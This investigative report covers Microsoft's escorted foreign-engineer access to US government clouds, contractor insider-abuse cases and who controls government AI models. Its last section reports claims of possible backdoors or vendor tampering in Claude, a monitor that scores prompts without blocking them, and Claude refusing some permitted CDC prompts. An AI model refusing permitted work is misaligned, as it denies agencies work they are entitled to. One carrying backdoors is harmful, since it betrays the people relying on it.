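Microsoft told ProPublica that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". Escorts with clearances did the hands-on work, after training on protecting sensitive data, preventing harm and using the system's specific commands. The company said the arrangement was consistent with government requirements, and that the government had approved it after Microsoft described it to them. It also said it assumed anyone with access to its working systems could pose a risk, "regardless of location or role", so it had added other layers of protection.

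One of these was an internal review called Lockbox, meant to determine whether a request was safe or raised concerns. A spokesperson said that Lockbox was built into the system and involved a Microsoft employee in the United States, but would not explain how it worked. How useful it was depends on what that employee saw, which the public does not know. A reviewer who saw only a summary, such as "restart the failed servers", would have approved Erickson's malicious script as well as a harmless one. If the reviewer read the actual commands and had the skill to understand them, Lockbox could have made up for much of what the escorts lacked.

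Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, said he had helped develop the escort concept from the start. He said audit logs and other safeguards could alert Microsoft or the government to a problem, and he judged the remaining risk "minimal". Logs can do this when someone sets an alarm for a particular action, such as creating an administrator account. But a command is no easier to interpret in a log than on the escort's screen, so someone with the right expertise has to read it. Logs may also deter a dishonest employee who fears prosecution, though an engineer in China would have little reason to fear an American court.

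Microsoft also cited automated code reviews, in which software scans new code for security weaknesses. These scans are good at finding common programming mistakes, but less suited to catching a firewall rule that works as written and admits the wrong people. It is also unclear whether Microsoft's scans covered commands pasted in during a live session or only changes to its products.

Two of the program's creators questioned whether foreign engineers posed a special danger. Crowley said he once asked a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had written the code in a product from another government supplier, such as IBM, and the official could not say for certain. He argued that if agencies already accepted software of unknown origin, they should treat the cloud the same way. His point about consistency is fair, but suppliers and customers can test a finished product before it is installed,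 while a command pasted into a working system takes effect at once. An engineer working on a live repair also learns about that particular system.

Erickson said he had no reason to suspect people more because of where they came from, which is reasonable as a judgment about individual engineers. The security experts whom ProPublica interviewed worried mostly about what the Chinese government could make an engineer do. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale Law School, said that officials there could collect data for any purpose they deemed legitimate and could place an intelligence officer in one of the jobs. He also said that a Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security forces. An engineer under that kind of pressure would be a coerced insider, and no assessment of character at hiring would reveal the problem.

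Microsoft had recent evidence that China wanted this sort of information. While it was developing the escort program, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole the personal information of more than 22 million people, most of whom had applied for US security clearances. The hackers had first targeted a government contractor.

### No public evidence of a compromise

There is no publicly known case of an engineer using an escort to spy on or sabotage a government system. Harry Coker, a former senior CIA and NSA official who later became national cyber director, wondered whether the arrangement could explain some of the attacks on the United States, but he offered no evidence that it did.

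The most obvious candidate for a breach involving digital escorts is the 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers took about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board investigated and blamed security lapses at Microsoft. Its report did not mention digital escorts, but this is weak evidence that they played no part. Coker and John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer under President Biden, both sat on the board, but neither could remember it discussing escorts, and Sherman had not known they existed.

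The absence of a known case is some evidence against frequent or crude sabotage, because servers that fail repeatedly after repairs attract attention. It is much weaker evidence against quiet spying, because an engineer who wrote down how the department had arranged its network and passed the notes to an intelligence agency would have left no trace in the cloud.

### How the government came to approve it

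In June 2016, Microsoft announced that FedRAMP had authorized it to handle some of the most sensitive unclassified data. It then had to submit regular security plans to the Defense Department, and it has maintained that it disclosed the escorts in them. ProPublica obtained the plan dated February 28, 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, in several paragraphs under the heading "Escorted Access", Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel" when they requested access to Azure Government, its cloud for public agencies.

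Microsoft did not mention China or foreign engineers anywhere in the plan. An official reading those paragraphs could easily have pictured an employee in Seattle who was still waiting for a background check. Microsoft says its earlier plans, going back years, had similar wording.

Microsoft declined to comment on the omissions, so there is no way to know whether it meant to obscure anything. But it had created the escort system because the department reserved this work for US citizens, nationals and permanent residents, so it must have known that officials would care most about the engineers' nationality.

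DISA could also have found out by asking a fairly ordinary question. Its staff reviewed and accepted a plan that said unscreened people would get access to a sensitive system, but apparently did not ask who those people were. Sherman called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor", though he put the main blame on Microsoft.

An outside assessor, Kratos, was supposed to help catch such gaps. Microsoft hired the company to guide it through its first FedRAMP and Defense Department authorizations, and then to assess it every year. Microsoft says it demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but never directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer questions about whether its assessors knew that the unscreened people could be foreigners.

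A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos on several reviews told ProPublica, "The government approved what we paid Kratos to tell the government to approve." Kratos "vehemently" denied that it offered pay-for-play services and noted that an independent non-profit group audits its impartiality. FedRAMP requires companies to use an assessor of this kind, so Microsoft was following the rules. A former official at the General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, compared the system to a restaurant choosing and paying its own health inspector.

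In two cases that did not involve escorts, the government also approved cloud services while important questions remained unanswered. Nextgov's *Pentagon didn't check risks before authorizing cloud services, watchdog finds* (2023) reported that the Defense Department's inspector general found that officials authorizing commercial clouds had not reviewed all the required documents. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported that FedRAMP approved another large Microsoft cloud product even though its reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protected data moving between servers.

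### The warnings before 2025

A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica that they had opposed the idea from the beginning as too risky, and that Crowley and Tom Keane, then the vice president in charge of Microsoft's cloud platform, had dismissed the concerns. Crowley did not recall the discussion and Keane did not respond. The anonymous escort repeatedly raised the skills gap with Microsoft over several years, most recently in April 2025, and also raised it with Insight Global's lawyers. The escort said Microsoft thanked them each time, but it is not clear that either company did anything more.

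One warning reached the government in 2024, when Tom Schiller, a software developer who had briefly worked for Insight Global as a contractor, contacted a Defense Department hotline and wrote to several members of Congress. By July his complaint was with the inspector general's office at DISA, which interviewed him under oath and, according to Schiller, three other people connected to Insight Global. The office closed the case in August. It told Schiller that the matter was one for DISA's management and that it had referred his information to them.

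Schiller was right about the basic facts of digital escorting, but he also called it a "CYBER 9-11" and believed that Microsoft was collaborating with the Chinese Communist Party. ProPublica found no proof of his broader theories. The inspector general's office did not cite doubts about his credibility when it closed the case.

DISA's managers should therefore have known about the escorts by the autumn of 2024. Yet when reporters asked about them in 2025, a DISA spokesman contacted more than three dozen people at the agency and reported that "literally no one seems to know anything about this". Following a tip from Microsoft, the reporters suggested that he search the company's security plan for the word "escort". A few days later the agency confirmed that it used escorts "in select unclassified environments". The reporters also found public evidence of the practice in the job advertisements,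 LinkedIn profiles and several Microsoft patents related to digital escorting.

### The civilian agencies

Microsoft's engineers in China also helped maintain clouds for civilian departments. In late July 2025, ProPublica reported that they had worked for years on the Government Community Cloud, which Microsoft offers for sensitive but unclassified information. Its users included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used it for criminal and civil investigations and lawsuits. Microsoft confirmed that it had used a similar escort arrangement for the Government Community Cloud.

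FedRAMP had approved this cloud for "moderate" impact data, meaning that a breach would have serious but not catastrophic effects. That rating may understate the cloud's value to a spy. Coker said a foreign intelligence service could use what it learned in these systems to "swim upstream" to more sensitive ones. Rex Booth, a former federal cybersecurity official, pointed out that AI can now analyze large stores of unclassified data quickly and may reveal things that no single document would.

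Microsoft said it had disclosed the civilian arrangement to FedRAMP as well, but would not release the documents or say whether they mentioned China. It suggested it would stop using engineers in China for these customers too, but did not say who would replace them.

ProPublica asked the other large cloud companies about their practices. Amazon Web Services and Oracle said they did not use support staff in China for federal customers, which leaves open whether they use staff in other countries. Google said it had no digital escort program, and that the people supporting its sensitive government systems met the US requirements on location, citizenship and clearance. Nobody appears to have checked these statements independently. Some individual contractors have secretly passed their government work to people abroad, but Microsoft's arrangement was company policy.

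### Microsoft's change and the department's inquiries

On July 18, 2025, within days of the first report, Microsoft's chief communications officer, Frank Shaw, said the company had made sure that no engineering teams in China were providing technical assistance for Defense Department clouds (Washington Examiner, *Microsoft no longer using Chinese engineers to maintain Pentagon computer systems*, 2025). Shaw's statement did not cover engineers in other countries, and Microsoft later declined to say whether it would keep using escorts.

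Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further, writing on X that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the Defense Department's systems. He also signed a memo ordering a two-week review of the department's cloud services, according to Edwards (2025) in the trade publication ExecutiveGov. By late August his office had finished investigating technology companies' use of foreign staff and had identified "possible actions", which it would not describe.

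That same month, the department told ProPublica that using foreign engineers under escort for "infrastructure support" might be "an acceptable risk", depending partly on the engineer's country. This was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's post. The department said such engineers would have "view-only" capabilities rather than "hands-on" access. That would change very little unless it also stopped them from proposing commands, because Microsoft's engineers in China had not had hands-on access either.

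In a video on August 27, Hegseth said Chinese nationals would no longer support the department's clouds, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He also said the department had sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust". According to ProPublica, this is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead the government to end a contract if the company doesn't fix the problem. The department did not release the letter.

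Hegseth also opened an investigation into whether the engineers in China had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about", and required a new outside audit of the escort program. The investigation was difficult because engineers had supplied commands for nearly a decade, and the logs might well record who entered each command but not its real purpose.

### The September 2025 rules

In September 2025 the department revised its security requirements for cloud companies. The new rules, as quoted by ProPublica, allow only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on its clouds. This ends support from China but permits it from countries such as India or European Union members. Foreign engineers still need an escort, who must now be "technically qualified in the code/system or technology they are providing access to".

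This restores the condition in NIST's older guidelines that Microsoft's program had neglected, but it also brings back the original problem of cost. Companies that apply the rule strictly will need escorts who understand each system they open to an engineer, and it may then be simpler to have the escorts do the repairs themselves. A short training course might count as a qualification if companies apply the rule loosely. It is unclear who will test the escorts' knowledge, or how.

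Companies must also keep detailed audit logs that identify both the escort and the engineer, give their countries of origin, and record the commands executed and settings changed. Naming both people is an improvement because the escort enters the commands, so a log that recorded only the account would attribute the engineer's work to the escort. The new logs would also let an investigator collect everything a particular engineer had supplied. They might not expose a malicious script, though, because an entry stating that an escort ran "fix_servers.sh" is of little use unless the company also saved a copy of the file.

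### The December 2025 law

Congress banned cloud support from adversary countries in the annual defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The ban is section 1692, "Prohibition on Access to DOD Cloud-Based Resources by Certain Individuals", according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). GovWin, a research service for government contractors, published this summary three days before the signing, after negotiators had settled the text. The law also orders new security policies for the Defense Department's AI systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

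The countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and GovWin's summary also lists other designated adversaries. The ban covers maintenance, administration, operation, use, receipt of information and any other direct or indirect access. It applies even when a US citizen supervises the person, so a company cannot avoid it by providing an escort, however well qualified. The department must also review its existing cloud contracts for violations.

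Published summaries differ on whom the law excludes. GovWin describes the ban as applying to citizens of the listed countries. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025), which covered the final bill, describes it as applying to people "physically located" in them. A ban based on location would exclude an American working from Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen working from Toronto, and one based on citizenship would do the opposite.

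The provision more likely refers to people's location than to their citizenship. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* refers to "individuals in covered nations", and ProPublica refers to anyone "based in" them. An earlier House draft used citizenship, as GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 NDAA* explains, and its title included "Not Citizens of the United States or Allied Countries". The final title has only "Certain Individuals". GovWin's summary of the finished bill closely matches its summary of the draft, so it may have kept the old wording by mistake.

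On either reading, the law does not exclude engineers who are both citizens and residents of India or an EU country. It is therefore much narrower than Hegseth's "from any country", and Congress left the rest to the department's own rules.

The law's treatment of "indirect access" could settle whether it covers view-only support, at least for the four named countries. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), proposed by Representative Elise Stefanik in September 2025, would have covered anyone who received or derived technical information about a system, including its settings, network layout, security controls or access logs. An engineer diagnosing a fault over a video call would learn some of these things without entering a command. The final law also prohibits receiving information, according to GovWin, although Congress may not have kept Stefanik's exact definition.

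### What the inquiries found

The department has not published the results of the investigation or the outside audit that Hegseth announced in August 2025. It did not respond when ProPublica asked about their status that December, and later told ProPublica that it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

In March 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General began a separate audit, announced as *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026). The new law and its explanatory statement required this audit of contractors "located in countries of concern", another sign that Congress had location in mind. No report from the audit appears to be public yet.

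The law also required the defense secretary to brief the congressional defense committees by June 1, 2026, and then every year for three years. The later briefings must cover how well the controls are working and any security incidents. It is unclear whether the first briefing took place on time. Even if it did, the secretary had to brief only the committees, which may keep the contents private.

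## How often do contractors misuse administrator access?

Nobody outside the government knows how often contractors misuse administrator access, and the government may not know either. No misuse of Microsoft's digital escorts is publicly known, but US prosecutors have charged other contractors with copying government files, deleting government databases or letting someone else work under their names. These cases show what misuse looks like and how long it can last. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because some misuse never reaches a court and nobody has published the number of contractors with administrator access.

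### The database deletions at Opexus

The clearest case of destruction involves the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who were engineers at Opexus, a Washington company. More than 45 federal agencies use its software to manage audits, investigations and requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Opexus also stored some agencies' data on its own servers in Ashburn, Virginia. It fired both brothers in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. About an hour later, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), Muneeb had deleted about 96 databases of government information.

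Both brothers had been to prison for hacking, and Sohaib had misused his access as a contractor before. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, describes how Sohaib took passport and visa records while he was an IT support contractor at the State Department, including one belonging to a federal agent who was investigating him. The brothers had also planned to install a device at the department to give themselves remote access to its computers. In 2015 a court sentenced Muneeb to 39 months and Sohaib to 24, according to the Justice Department. Opexus hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib the following March. The company would not tell Bloomberg whether it had checked their backgrounds.

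Opexus learned of the convictions when it wanted Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The job would have given him access to sensitive financial data, so the FDIC ran a background check. It then warned Opexus's head of information security that both brothers were insider threats, which gave Opexus good reason to expect trouble when it dismissed them.

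The company cut off only one brother in time. By about 4:50 p.m. it had disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection, and he tried and failed to get in five minutes later. Muneeb was still connected and told him so. At 4:56 Muneeb opened an agency's database, blocked other users from connecting to it or changing it, and deleted it. Two minutes later he deleted a database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases. According to the indictment, the brothers used the tool whenever they didn't know the database commands they needed.

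It is unclear why Muneeb's connection stayed open. Opexus's review found that the brothers had kept administrative access during the "offboarding" process. The simplest precaution would have been to disable both accounts and end any open connections before the meeting began. Requiring two people to approve the deletion of a live database would also have helped, as long as Muneeb could not switch off that requirement.

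Closing the network connection would not have stopped Muneeb from copying files already on his company laptop. At 6:22 p.m., an hour and a half after the firing, he plugged in a USB drive and copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Two days later, prosecutors allege, he tried at least three times to get into a DHS laptop.

Sohaib e-mailed dozens of federal employees to say that Opexus let people without clearances, including him, work on their data. He also said that everyone used the same username and password to reach the databases. He was not a neutral witness, but the FBI looked into his claims. If he was right about the password, anyone who knew it and could still reach the network could have logged in to the databases, even after their own account was disabled.

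### What Opexus recovered

No public source gives the number of databases Opexus restored. The company's review found that the deletions had disabled two of its main products and permanently destroyed some data. Several agencies told people who had filed information requests in the four days starting February 14 that their requests were lost. This would fit Opexus having restored its systems from a copy made on February 14, though the company has not confirmed this. At the Export-Import Bank, the outage affected every request submitted between February 18 and March 18.

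Early accounts understated the damage. Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm that investigated the incident, counted more than 30 deleted databases, about a third of the number in the indictment. Opexus told customers it had no evidence that the brothers had taken sensitive customer information, although Mandiant found that data had been copied to the USB drive. A federal agency that reviewed the investigation said this contradiction raised "serious concerns" about the company's claims.

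Mandiant also missed the brothers' malicious activity beyond this incident. On February 1, more than two weeks before the firing, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through the EEOC's website. Sohaib looked it up in the database, which evidently stored it in readable form, and it was later used to log in to that person's e-mail account. According to the indictment, Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords in all from Opexus's network and used them to get into hundreds of e-mail accounts. He was still booking travel with a victim's airline miles on December 1, 2025.

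### Where the prosecutions stand

Federal agents arrested the brothers on December 3, 2025, nearly ten months after the deletions, according to the Justice Department's announcement, *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*. Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. He did not plead guilty to the separate charge of stealing IRS records, which included tax information on at least 450 people.

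Sohaib nearly pleaded guilty on the same day. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia recounts that he had signed a plea agreement and a statement of facts. When the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he answered "no" and backed out. He then chose to represent himself and argued that he had felt pressured to sign. The judge found no sign of coercion and let prosecutors show the jury the statement of facts, with all mention of the plea removed.

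On May 7 the jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. He faces up to 21 years in prison, according to the announcement republished by the housing department's inspector general. The court first scheduled his sentencing for September 9, but by July the Justice Department's page listed only a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026, without saying which brother it was for.

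### Three contractors who copied files

Harold Martin, the Booz Allen contractor arrested in 2016, had been taking classified material for about two decades while working for a series of companies, and kept it in his house and car. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to retaining national defense information and received nine years in prison. Prosecutors did not show that he had given anything to anyone else. That may help explain why he went unnoticed for so long, since no leaked document led investigators to him.

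Charles Littlejohn, another Booz Allen employee, worked on contracts for the IRS. He admitted stealing Donald Trump's tax returns, which he gave to *The New York Times*, and later tax records on thousands of the country's wealthiest people, which he gave to ProPublica. Littlejohn was a user with very broad access to a database, not an administrator. He wrote broad searches so that the names he wanted would not stand out. To avoid the controls on large downloads, he uploaded the results to a private website and saved them from there to his own devices, including an iPod. He received five years in prison in 2024, the maximum for the one count he pleaded guilty to.

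Abraham Lemma provided IT support at the State Department under contract and held a Top Secret clearance. In August 2023, he was charged with passing defense information to a foreign government, which news organizations identified as Ethiopia. Prosecutors alleged that he copied text from dozens of intelligence reports over about eight months, deleted the classification markings and took the material out of the building. The department said it found the activity during a security review prompted by an unrelated leak elsewhere in the government. Without that leak, the activity might have continued for longer.

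### Two contractors who lent their identities

Minh Vong, a Maryland man, took a job in 2023 with a Virginia company that assigned him to a Federal Aviation Administration contract, working on software that several agencies used to manage sensitive national defense information. Vong put remote access software on the laptop the company sent him, and someone in Shenyang, China, did the job for about four months. Vong admitted that he had used similar fraud to get work at 13 or more companies, which paid over $970,000 for it. In December 2025, a court sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

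In both Vong's case and Microsoft's escort arrangement, a person in China worked on a US government system through an American's credentials. Microsoft's escorts at least watched the session and could end it, while Vong's employer did not know that the other person existed.

In October 2026 John Kurrle, a 62-year-old defense contractor with a Top Secret clearance, pleaded guilty to helping a North Korean scheme that places remote workers in American companies. Others used Kurrle's identity and clearance to apply for at least 88 jobs and received nine offers (Kapko 2026, *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*). Companies sent laptops to Kurrle's home in Virginia, and he kept them running so that people abroad could work on them remotely. The laptops would have seemed to employers to be in the right place.

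One of the jobs was on a generative AI project for part of the US military. The company discovered the fraud on a video call to confirm that its new hire could legally work in the United States, because the person on the screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance. It ended the job after 32 hours of onboarding, before the impostor had done any work on the military contract. The longest job held under Kurrle's name lasted about three weeks. Kurrle does not dispute that the scheme probably benefited North Korea, but says he did not know about the connection at the time. The court plans to sentence him on January 28, 2027.

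A clearance check could not have exposed Kurrle's scheme, because his clearance was real. The employer had to confirm that the person doing the work was the person who held the clearance, which in this case took only a look at the worker's face.

### The cases compared

| Person | Role | Act | Time before discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Martin | Contractor at several agencies, including the NSA | Copied and kept classified files | About 20 years | Guilty plea; nine years |
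| Charles Littlejohn | IRS contractor with broad database access | Copied and leaked tax records | About two years from the first theft to the first news story | Guilty plea; five years |
| Abraham Lemma | State Department IT support | Allegedly copied intelligence reports for a foreign government | About eight months | Charged in August 2023 |
| Minh Vong | Software developer on an aviation contract | Let someone in China do the work | About four months on that contract | Guilty plea; 15 months |
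| Muneeb Akhter | Opexus engineer with administrator access | Deleted databases; copied files and passwords | Days for the deletions; longer for the passwords | Guilty plea |
| Sohaib Akhter | Opexus engineer with administrator access | Joined the conspiracy; supplied a password | Not known | Convicted by a jury |
| John Kurrle | Cleared defense contractor | Lent his identity and clearance | About three weeks at most in any job | Guilty plea; sentencing due January 2027 |

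Of these seven people, only the Akhters clearly used an administrator's permissions to do harm. Littlejohn needed only a database account, and Lemma allegedly copied text from reports he could open. The list is therefore better evidence about contractors with broad access than about administrators in particular.

Martin, Littlejohn and Edward Snowden all worked for Booz Allen, but this is weak evidence that the company's staff are more likely to misuse their access than its rivals' staff. Booz Allen has employed a great many people in sensitive government jobs, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many, and how its rivals' staff behaved.

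None of the seven was charged with secretly changing a government system so that it kept running but behaved differently. The Akhters altered data only by destroying it, which customers noticed because the software stopped working. Secret changes may go unnoticed, or they may be rare because most people who abuse their access want money, revenge or documents.

### Negligence is a separate count

Contractors also cause breaches without meaning to. In October 2026 the FBI removed an Accenture contractor after an intrusion that may have exposed sensitive information about bureau employees. The bureau's cyber chief blamed the contractor's failure to apply an available security patch, according to *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This was the FBI's explanation of a breach of its own information, so it may be incomplete. An agency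 that depends on a contractor to install patches can still check that the contractor has done so.

An administrator who misses a patch fails to use privileged access, whereas the Akhters abused theirs. Automatic scans can find unpatched machines, and giving a named person a deadline can get them fixed. Neither step would have stopped Muneeb, who acted deliberately. A statistic on "insider incidents" that combines mistakes with deliberate abuse would probably count mostly mistakes, so it would be a poor measure of how many contractors are dishonest.

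### Why prosecutions undercount misuse

Prosecutors can charge only misuse that someone has discovered, and these cases suggest that discovery depends heavily on luck or on the offender's own behavior. Littlejohn's thefts became public because he gave the records to journalists. The Akhters' deletions caused outages. A contractor who copied files, sold them quietly and moved to another job would draw less attention.

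Discovered misuse does not always lead to a charge. A company may prefer to dismiss an employee quietly, particularly if it would otherwise have to tell its government customers that its controls failed. Intelligence agencies also have a reason to avoid a trial, which can force them to confirm which secrets the defendant took. If several people share an account, investigators may not be able to show who typed a command.

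The criminal charge doesn't always show what a contractor did. Vong and Kurrle pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which also covers many schemes that don't involve computers. Littlejohn pleaded guilty to disclosing tax information, and Martin to keeping defense documents. A researcher who searched court records only for computer crimes would find the Akhters but miss the other four people who pleaded guilty.

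Prosecutions also lag behind the crimes. The Akhters were arrested the same year they committed theirs, but prosecutors charged Littlejohn almost five years after his first theft. Any count of misuse in 2025 or 2026 is therefore bound to rise as prosecutors file more charges.

### The missing denominator

Calculating a rate of misuse requires the number of contractors who had administrator access as well as the number who misused it. The nearest public figure for the first number comes from continuous vetting, a system of automated checks that alerts the government when, for example, a clearance holder is arrested. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that about 948,000 employees of private companies were enrolled in September 2026, roughly a quarter of everyone in the system.

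Martin, Lemma and Kurrle held clearances, and dividing three people by 948,000 gives about one in 316,000. That rate is almost meaningless as a measure of risk. The three cases span more than two decades, while the 948,000 is a count at one moment. Most of those enrolled are presumably not administrators, so the group at risk is much smaller. The rate also leaves out contractors without clearances, such as the Akhters, who did more visible damage than any of the three.

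Alerts don't measure misuse, though they might help an agency decide whom to look at more closely. DHS handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter and rated 2 percent as high-risk, which would be around 10,000. But an alert records something about a person that may need attention, such as a debt or an arrest, and most people with alerts have done nothing to a computer system. The alerts also cover employees in every kind of job.

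No public study appears to report what share of government contractor administrators misuse their access. Industry surveys tend to report how many companies had an insider incident, or what it cost them. Even an accurate survey of this kind would not give the risk per administrator, because it would count a company with ten administrators the same as one with ten thousand.

A useful study would start with a complete list of contractor administrators at several agencies, then examine a random sample of their sessions closely enough to detect unreported misuse. Even compiling that list would be difficult. The NSA did not have a reliable count of its privileged users before Snowden's leaks, and in 2026 auditors found that another large agency could not produce one either.

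### Exposure at Customs and Border Protection

*DHS OIG Finds CBP IT Access Control Deficiencies* (Jamison, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a DHS agency. The inspector general reported that 76,000 users of CBP's network could reach a highly privileged service account, which is an account used by software rather than by a person. Any of them could have used it to change passwords, permissions or security settings, or to take over accounts with access to law enforcement and biometric data.

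The auditors found more than 100 other ways that users at CBP could have given themselves administrator access without authorization. In practice, an ordinary clerk was one or two steps away from being an administrator. An organization that counted administrators by job title would have missed nearly all of these users.

Jamison mentions no case of anyone abusing the account, and most of the 76,000 people probably did not know they could reach it. The figure counts everyone who had the opportunity, including government employees as well as contractors. The lack of reported abuse does not show that nobody used the access, because CBP could not identify every privileged account on its network or show that it had carried out the required periodic reviews. An intruder with one stolen password could also have used the same route.

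The audit also found that CBP was slow to disable the accounts of people who had left, the weakness that Muneeb Akhter exploited. CBP had not promptly disabled 15 percent of the contractor accounts that auditors identified as belonging to people who had left, or 20 percent of the employee accounts in their sample. Among employees who had moved to new positions within the agency, 17 percent kept access they no longer needed. Most people who leave a job never try their old password, so an agency can leave old accounts active for years without consequences. CBP accepted all 12 of the inspector general's recommendations and has begun removing the excess permissions.

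## Which contractors maintain government AI, and what can they reach?

The company that trains an AI model for the US government often does not run it. Another company may own the servers, and a third may build the program officials use. Each has its own administrators. The most detailed evidence about what they can reach comes from a 2026 dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The department said Anthropic might change Claude or switch it off during a military operation. Anthropic answered under oath that it could not reach the model once the department had installed it.

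### How the government runs AI models

In the simplest arrangement, an agency uses much the same service as any business. Its staff send requests over the internet to a model that the AI company or a cloud partner runs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This version has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. So people outside the agency could change how the model treated the agency's requests.

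The Defense Department has used separate versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic delivers the model to the department or to a prime contractor, and staff access it through partner companies' platforms. According to Anthropic, the military and intelligence agencies have used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

OpenAI announced a deal in February 2026 to supply models to the Department of War. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud and keeps control of the safeguards around them, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

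GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's platform for giving military staff access to AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in December 2025 with models from companies including Google and xAI, as Kraus recounts in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026). Hegseth later said that leading models would "very soon" be on every unclassified and classified network in the department. It is unclear who services the platform, which depends partly on whether the department bought finished applications or only rented servers to run its own.

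Other models sit inside products that a different company sells, so an agency can depend on a model it never bought directly. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplies the military with Maven, a system for analyzing intelligence and selecting targets. A company in Palantir's position controls the application, so it presumably decides which instructions and data the model receives. Some defense contractors have built Claude into their products to varying degrees, while others only used it to create them. Trade associations told the court that when the government banned Claude, their members had no clear guidance on what to do about such products.

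| Arrangement | Who patches the servers | Who updates the model | Who sets the system prompt | Who reads the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Claude at a civilian agency | Anthropic or a cloud partner | Anthropic | Unclear; probably the agency or whoever built its application | Anthropic's safeguards monitor use; other readers unclear |
| Claude Gov | Cloud companies, contractors or the department; the division is unclear | Anthropic trains a replacement, which the department tests | Unclear | Not Anthropic; otherwise unclear |
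| OpenAI's Defense Department service | Unclear | OpenAI trains new versions; who installs them is unclear | Unclear | Unclear; cleared OpenAI staff stay involved |
| GenAI.mil | Unclear | Google, xAI and others train new versions; who installs them is unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Models inside products such as Maven | Unclear | The model's maker trains new versions; who installs them is unclear | Probably the product's maker | Unclear |

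The gaps in the system prompt column matter because anyone who can edit the prompt can change the model's behavior without changing the weights. Who can access the logs is only slightly clearer. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores, though someone at the department or a hosting company presumably can.

### What the Defense Department said Anthropic could do

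Anthropic's contracts barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused.

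On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier on the grounds that its products could endanger national security systems. The department formally made the designation in early March.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page memo that justified the label. He had also been negotiating the contract with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He also warned that the model might "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, or contain hidden biases or backdoors. The memo cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails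 and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on a small news site that quotes extensively from a later court opinion.

Michael also said that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the two restrictions. Although this would have been a serious inconvenience in a crisis, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions on Claude Gov. A commander who ignored them would have broken the contract, but the model would have kept running.

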